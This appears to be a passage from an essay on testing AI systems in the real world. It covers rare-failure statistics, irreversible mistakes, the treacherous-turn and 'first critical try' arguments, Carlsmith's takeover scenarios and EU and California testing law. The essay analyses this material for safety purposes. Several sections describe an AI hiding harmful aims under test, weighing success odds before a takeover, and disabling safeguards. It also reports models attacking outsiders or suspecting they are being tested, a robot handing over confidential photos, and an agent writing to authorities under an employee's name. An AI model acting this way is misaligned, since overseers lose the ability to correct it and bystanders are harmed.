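A clean record can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes four ways the world changes around a reinforcement-learning system after release. The system's own actions change its environment, as when an agent gives generous discounts and customers learn to ask for more. Outside conditions change with the seasons, the market and wear on the machinery. The owners may change what they want from the system. And situations come up that no finite period of training could have included.

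Behdin and colleagues argue that a system that still gets reliable feedback after release should never stop learning. Many engineers think a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes, until people step in and retrain it, and that both the decline and the retraining carry risks. They recommend continuous checks and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

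Their best example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its makers use programmers' reactions to update it about every two hours. Programmers accepted 28% more of its suggestions after it began learning this way. Each version handles roughly 33 million requests, so a clean two-hour record could in principle show that the failure rate is below about one in 11 million. But that covers only failures someone notices within those two hours, and a programmer may accept a faulty suggestion and discover the bug months later. A shop agent would make about eight decisions in two hours, which would show almost nothing about its failure rate.

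Continual learning suits services with huge numbers of users, quick feedback and mistakes that do little harm. It doesn't make a small trial's clean record stronger evidence, because further training replaces the system the trial tested.

### What a small trial can find

By the same mathematics, a small trial is much better at finding common faults. The chance that a failure with probability p appears at least once in n independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to a trial of 1,000 decisions, followed by a release in which many copies make a million decisions a day.

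| How often the failure happens | Chance that the trial reveals it | Cases per day after release |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 decisions | More than 99.9% | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Once in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Once in a million | 0.1% | 1 |

A trial of a few weeks in a real shop will probably expose the faults that would have caused the most trouble, including ones that nobody thought to test for. But it will almost certainly miss a fault that happens once in 100,000 decisions. OpenAI's replays of recorded conversations have a similar limit, at about one in 200,000 messages.

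Developers can deal with the remaining faults by expanding in small steps. For an observer with no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9% chance of a first failure during a step that adds 10% to total use so far. Going straight to 100 times as much use raises the chance to 99%. With small steps, fewer copies are running when the failure happens, so people can stop them before it happens again, though the failure is no less likely in the long run.

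Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a car can be released despite some uncertainty about its safety if the expected level of safety is acceptable and the developer can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly afterwards. This is reasonable only if people can survive the first failure and correct it.

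## Which mistakes cannot be allowed, and who decides?

The simplest argument for letting an AI system make mistakes early is that it can prevent many more mistakes later. Suppose a shop agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and its developers learn enough from 10,000 supervised decisions to cut that to one in 10,000. The agent makes about 10 mistakes during the trial. If it then makes 10 million decisions after release, it gets about 1,000 of them wrong instead of 10,000, so the trial prevents about 9,000 mistakes.

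Let n be the number of decisions in the trial and N the number after release. The error rate is p₀ before the correction and p₁ after it, an early mistake costs E on average, and a later one costs L. Leaving out the cost of running the trial,

net benefit = N(p₀ − p₁)L − np₀E

With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile unless an early mistake does more than 900 times as much harm as a later one. Supervision should make early mistakes less harmful, so the case for the trial looks very strong.

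The case for a trial looks weaker if a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. Suppose one decision in 100,000 causes a disaster that costs as much as a million ordinary mistakes. The trial then has about a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its expected cost is about 11 times what it saves. Canceling the trial won't help if the company releases the agent anyway, because the agent's 10 million decisions after release would cause about 100 disasters. Running the trial probably won't help either, since it will most likely end without a disaster that would reveal the risk.

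To keep the chance of even one disaster in 10 million decisions below 5%, the developers need a disaster rate below about one in 200 million. By the rule of three, 10,000 decisions without a disaster show only that the rate is below three in 10,000, and that upper bound is 60,000 times too high. So they have to prevent disasters another way, such as with a spending limit that the bank enforces.

### Mistakes that prevent correction

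The arithmetic also assumes that somebody can still fix the system after each mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gives a counterexample in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Engineers could not reach NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars for repairs, so they had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

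An AI agent could do something similar without bad intent. If its operators ask it to delete unused accounts, it might delete the one they would use to switch it off.

| Mistake | What people can still do |
|---|---|
| A robot misfolds a shirt | Fold it again |
| A shop agent wastes $1,000 | Absorb the loss and fix the agent |
| A test car injures a child | Compensate the family and fix the car, but not undo the injury |
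| An agent locks out its operators | Perhaps nothing until they regain control |

Misfolded shirts and wasted money can be acceptable in a trial because engineers learn from them. Injuries are harder to justify, however much engineers learn. Mistakes that lock engineers out are a special case because they can stop them from using what they have learned.

### The argument from the first critical try

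Some researchers think that the most important test of a very powerful AI will be one that people cannot repeat. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some dangerous options exist only once a system has real power.
2. Tests that people can be sure of surviving do not include those options.
3. A capable system with harmful aims may behave well until it has them.
4. Developers will therefore first learn what the system does with such power when it already has it.
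5. If it misuses the power, people may no longer be able to correct it.

Nate Soares illustrates the gap between tests and real power in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator and first makes him mock dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up. His behavior is weak evidence of what he will do when he can order the army to intimidate parliament. Soares thinks a good enough theory of how AI minds work could help bridge the gap, but warns that "Most theories don't work on the first real try".

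Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison, arguing that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. He writes of safe experiments in general that "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe."

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of sudden change in behavior the *treacherous turn* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a future where self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, find it "behaving cooperatively and showing good judgment", and let it out. Once it is strong enough, it attacks "without warning or provocation".

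A simple calculation shows why its behavior could change while its aims stay the same. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at V, continued cooperation at C, and being caught at zero. If its chance of success is p, it attacks when

p × V > C

With V = 100 and C = 20, it cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 20%. If its chance never exceeds 1% in tests, it will pass all of them, and so will an AI with no wish to take over. The café's sales records had a similar flaw, because they covered only the hours when it was open.

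Bostrom also describes a version that needs no early deception. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy at first gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more reliably. Nobody could have predicted this from its earlier conduct, because the AI had not yet thought of it.

Waymo's traffic jam during the San Francisco power cut showed that a system without harmful aims can still pose dangers that appear only with greater reach. But Waymo could pause its service that evening and change the software. Bostrom, Soares and Yudkowsky worry about a failure after which nobody could pause or correct the system.

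### Why others expect more warning

Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, examines the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that a first try can be low-risk even when failure would be final. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and that is a very good bet. People also sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar situations where less is at stake. The important question is whether safer situations are similar enough to teach developers what they need to know.

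Several researchers think people will learn a lot from survivable mistakes. The discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", and Sam Marks, who says AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith writes that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures", for example by catching an AI that attempts a takeover and fails.

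Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but argues that they won't learn enough. NASA had experience with earlier probes, vacuum chambers and an excellent grasp of physics, but it still lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapor that had leaked slowly during 11 months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth had not reproduced. Developers understand the inside of an AI much less well than NASA understood the probe's fuel lines.

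One example doesn't show how often such preparation fails, and the moon landing is an example of it succeeding. As one participant in the *Irretrievability* discussion argued, the disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and we can't determine that from historical analogies.

Part of it can be written as a probability. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hiding harmful aims. An AI that is hiding them gives itself away in a share s of tests, and one that isn't always passes. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI is hiding something after n clean tests is

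0.1(1 − s)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9]

If s is one in 100, 100 clean tests lower the chance from 10% to about 3.9%. If s is one in 10,000, the same tests lower it only to 9.9%. Marks's reply implies that s will be high at first, while Bostrom's story requires it to be close to zero by the time the AI is dangerous.

Catching an AI helps only if developers then remove the cause. If they only train it not to repeat the behavior they caught, they may lower s without changing its aims. The 2026 security incidents illustrate this difficulty. Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while people could still stop it, which is the kind of early warning that Carlsmith and Marks hope for. Later Claude models attacked much less in tests, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested.

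Researchers could estimate s by deliberately giving models hidden aims and asking testers who don't know about the aims to find them. If the testers do worse as the models become more capable, that supports Bostrom's side. Researchers can also check whether a repair developed on a weak model still works on a stronger one with more authority. The repairs that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested carried over to larger models, which is encouraging, but that step is small compared with the one that worries Yudkowsky. No experiment that people could be sure of surviving can test the larger step directly.

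### Could people avoid a single decisive test?

Another reply is that power may grow gradually and remain spread among many people and machines. Developers would then get to correct a long series of AIs before any of them could overpower everyone else. Carlsmith separates four situations in which AIs could take control from humanity:

| What AIs could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI takes over alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
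| Several AIs take over by working together | Relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stopping them from coordinating |
| Many AIs seek power separately at about the same time | Hard to prevent, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Many AIs seek power separately over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and that this may be possible. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs. To stop a superintelligent hacker, for example, people might need a superintelligent defender, and the two could in principle join forces. If AI development continues unabated, he thinks some group of AIs will probably become able to take over, though this doesn't mean they would choose to.

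Copies of one model may also fail together without coordinating, as Waymo's cars did when several of them entered the same closed lanes. Having many AIs is therefore safer than having just one only if they don't share faults.

Developers can also try to make failures recoverable. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this approach to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Its premise is that even if developers can't solve alignment, they "can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment". In general, a failure is recoverable if

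time to notice + time to correct < time until the damage is permanent

Waymo took weeks to send out its school-bus fix, but it could restrict driving in floodwater within hours. Being able to stop a system quickly gives engineers time to work on a better repair that takes longer.

Yudkowsky objects that a safeguard can fail too, as Viking's radio link did. An AI with harmful aims might also attack the safeguard, a danger the Viking mission did not face. Anthropic's approach therefore depends on safeguards that an AI cannot disable, while the argument that there will be a first critical try assumes that an AI will eventually be able to disable all of them.

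These concerns are a reason to be careful about what each stage of a trial adds, but not to keep a laundry robot out of 20 homes, since no such robot could take over anything. If developers deny an agent access to its own controls, no trial, however long, will show how the agent would use that access. Practice cannot safely teach judgment about such an option, so the limit should stay in place. Askell and Carlsmith similarly keep a few absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution for the gravest cases.

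### People who never agreed to take part

The ten early mistakes in the shop example affect particular people, who may never benefit from the 9,000 mistakes prevented later. A company accepts the risk of a trial, and so do the families who invite its robot into their homes. But Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and she had not agreed to take any risk.

A company testing self-driving cars can't get consent from every person who might cross a street, and if it had to, one refusal would stop the trial. Student drivers may use public roads without pedestrians' consent, but under conditions set by a government that voters can change. A company's test fleet differs from a student driver because one fault can affect every car at once and the company keeps the profits.

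The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for judging it. Some limit harm. There should be no other reasonable way to learn what the experiment would show, and the people in charge should contain the risks, watch for problems, expand deliberately and be able to stop. Others concern consent and fairness. People exposed to the experiment should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and anyone harmed should be compensated if the harm cannot be reversed.

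The requirement that no other reasonable method exist is hard for trials in this field to meet. If a robot's grip improves as much with practice in a good simulator as in a home, developers can't justify exposing a visitor to the robot by its need to learn to grip. They could more easily justify it by the need to discover situations nobody had imagined, which a simulator can't supply.

Withdrawal is also easy for some people and nearly impossible for others. A family can send a robot back, but a pedestrian can avoid test cars only by staying off the streets where they drive.

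Robots create risks for bystanders beyond collisions. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that robots' sensors can gather data about people who have not given informed consent, and that developers may use this data to train later models. Their example of irreversible harm is a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passerby. They argue that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover the full range of risks, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification and clearer rules on who pays for damage.

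The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* points out that a home robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room and may memorize the floor plan and the family's schedule. The paper also describes an experiment in which Claude, which refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, controlled a robot and, on request, used its camera to photograph confidential material and handed over the picture. Good conduct in chat therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct when a model controls a robot in someone's home.

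The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that current robot models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts on controlled benchmarks. It worries more about models that do very well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm than about these visible failures, which would keep customers away. Bystanders are especially exposed to this harm because a good test record encourages the developer to remove the supervisor.

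### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act offers three routes for trials before a product reaches the market. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added one of them, Article 60a, and amended the rules for the other two.

| Route | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox (Articles 57 to 59) | Development, training, testing and validation, possibly in the real world | A plan agreed with the authorities, and appropriate safeguards |
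| Article 60 | Real-world testing of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring, and in products such as medical devices | An approved plan, consent, qualified oversight and reversible decisions |
| Article 60a | Real-world testing of high-risk systems in cars, aircraft and machinery, if a member state allows it | An agreed plan, consent and qualified oversight |

Only the sandbox explicitly covers training. Each member state, alone or with other countries, must have at least one in operation by August 2, 2027. The sandbox articles apply to cars and machinery only to the extent that the laws on those products have incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The deadline for machinery is August 2, 2028.

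*Article 60* requires a company to submit its testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The company must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

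Before the test starts, the company must explain the test's nature, aims and any possible inconvenience to participants and get their informed consent, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. *Article 60* makes an exception to the consent requirement for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

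These rights belong to "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. It doesn't mention bystanders. If a robot folds laundry in an apartment, the family members taking part are subjects, but a neighbor who passes it on the stairs probably isn't. Data-protection law still covers recordings of her, and the company is liable under the ordinary rules for any damage the test causes. She may therefore be compensated if the test harms her, even though nobody asked her to accept the risk.

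The 2026 amendment also created a gap for robots. It moved machinery, which includes many robots, under Article 60a. That article keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and oversight, but omits the requirement that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The omission may be realistic, since a collision can't be reversed, but it lifts the condition from the machines whose mistakes are hardest to undo. National rules must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, so a member state could require an emergency stop or a speed limit.

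Some household robots may fall outside these testing rules. Under the European Union's revised definition, software has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property; intending it for convenience or automation is not enough. Software whose failure would endanger people can still qualify as a safety component, but it is unclear how this would apply to a robot's shirt-folding program.

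The new provisions on real-world testing have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Most of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems start later, on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

### California's permits

California regulates self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. This resembles van de Poel's condition that developers expand deliberately, with a public body deciding when they may move to the next stage.

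Bystanders have little direct say. Under California's rules, a company applying to test without a driver has had to notify local authorities in writing, but has not needed their consent or that of residents. Regulators act for the public and can withdraw permission when they learn of a problem. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, in both cases only after people on the road had been exposed to the fault.

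Neither system covers most of what a language-model agent does. The agent that managed the Stockholm café hired baristas, and European law treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI. It also ordered eggs and wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name. A company testing an agent only on tasks like these two would not need approval under Article 60. The company running such a trial largely decides which mistakes to risk, and the people who receive the emails may not know they are part of it.
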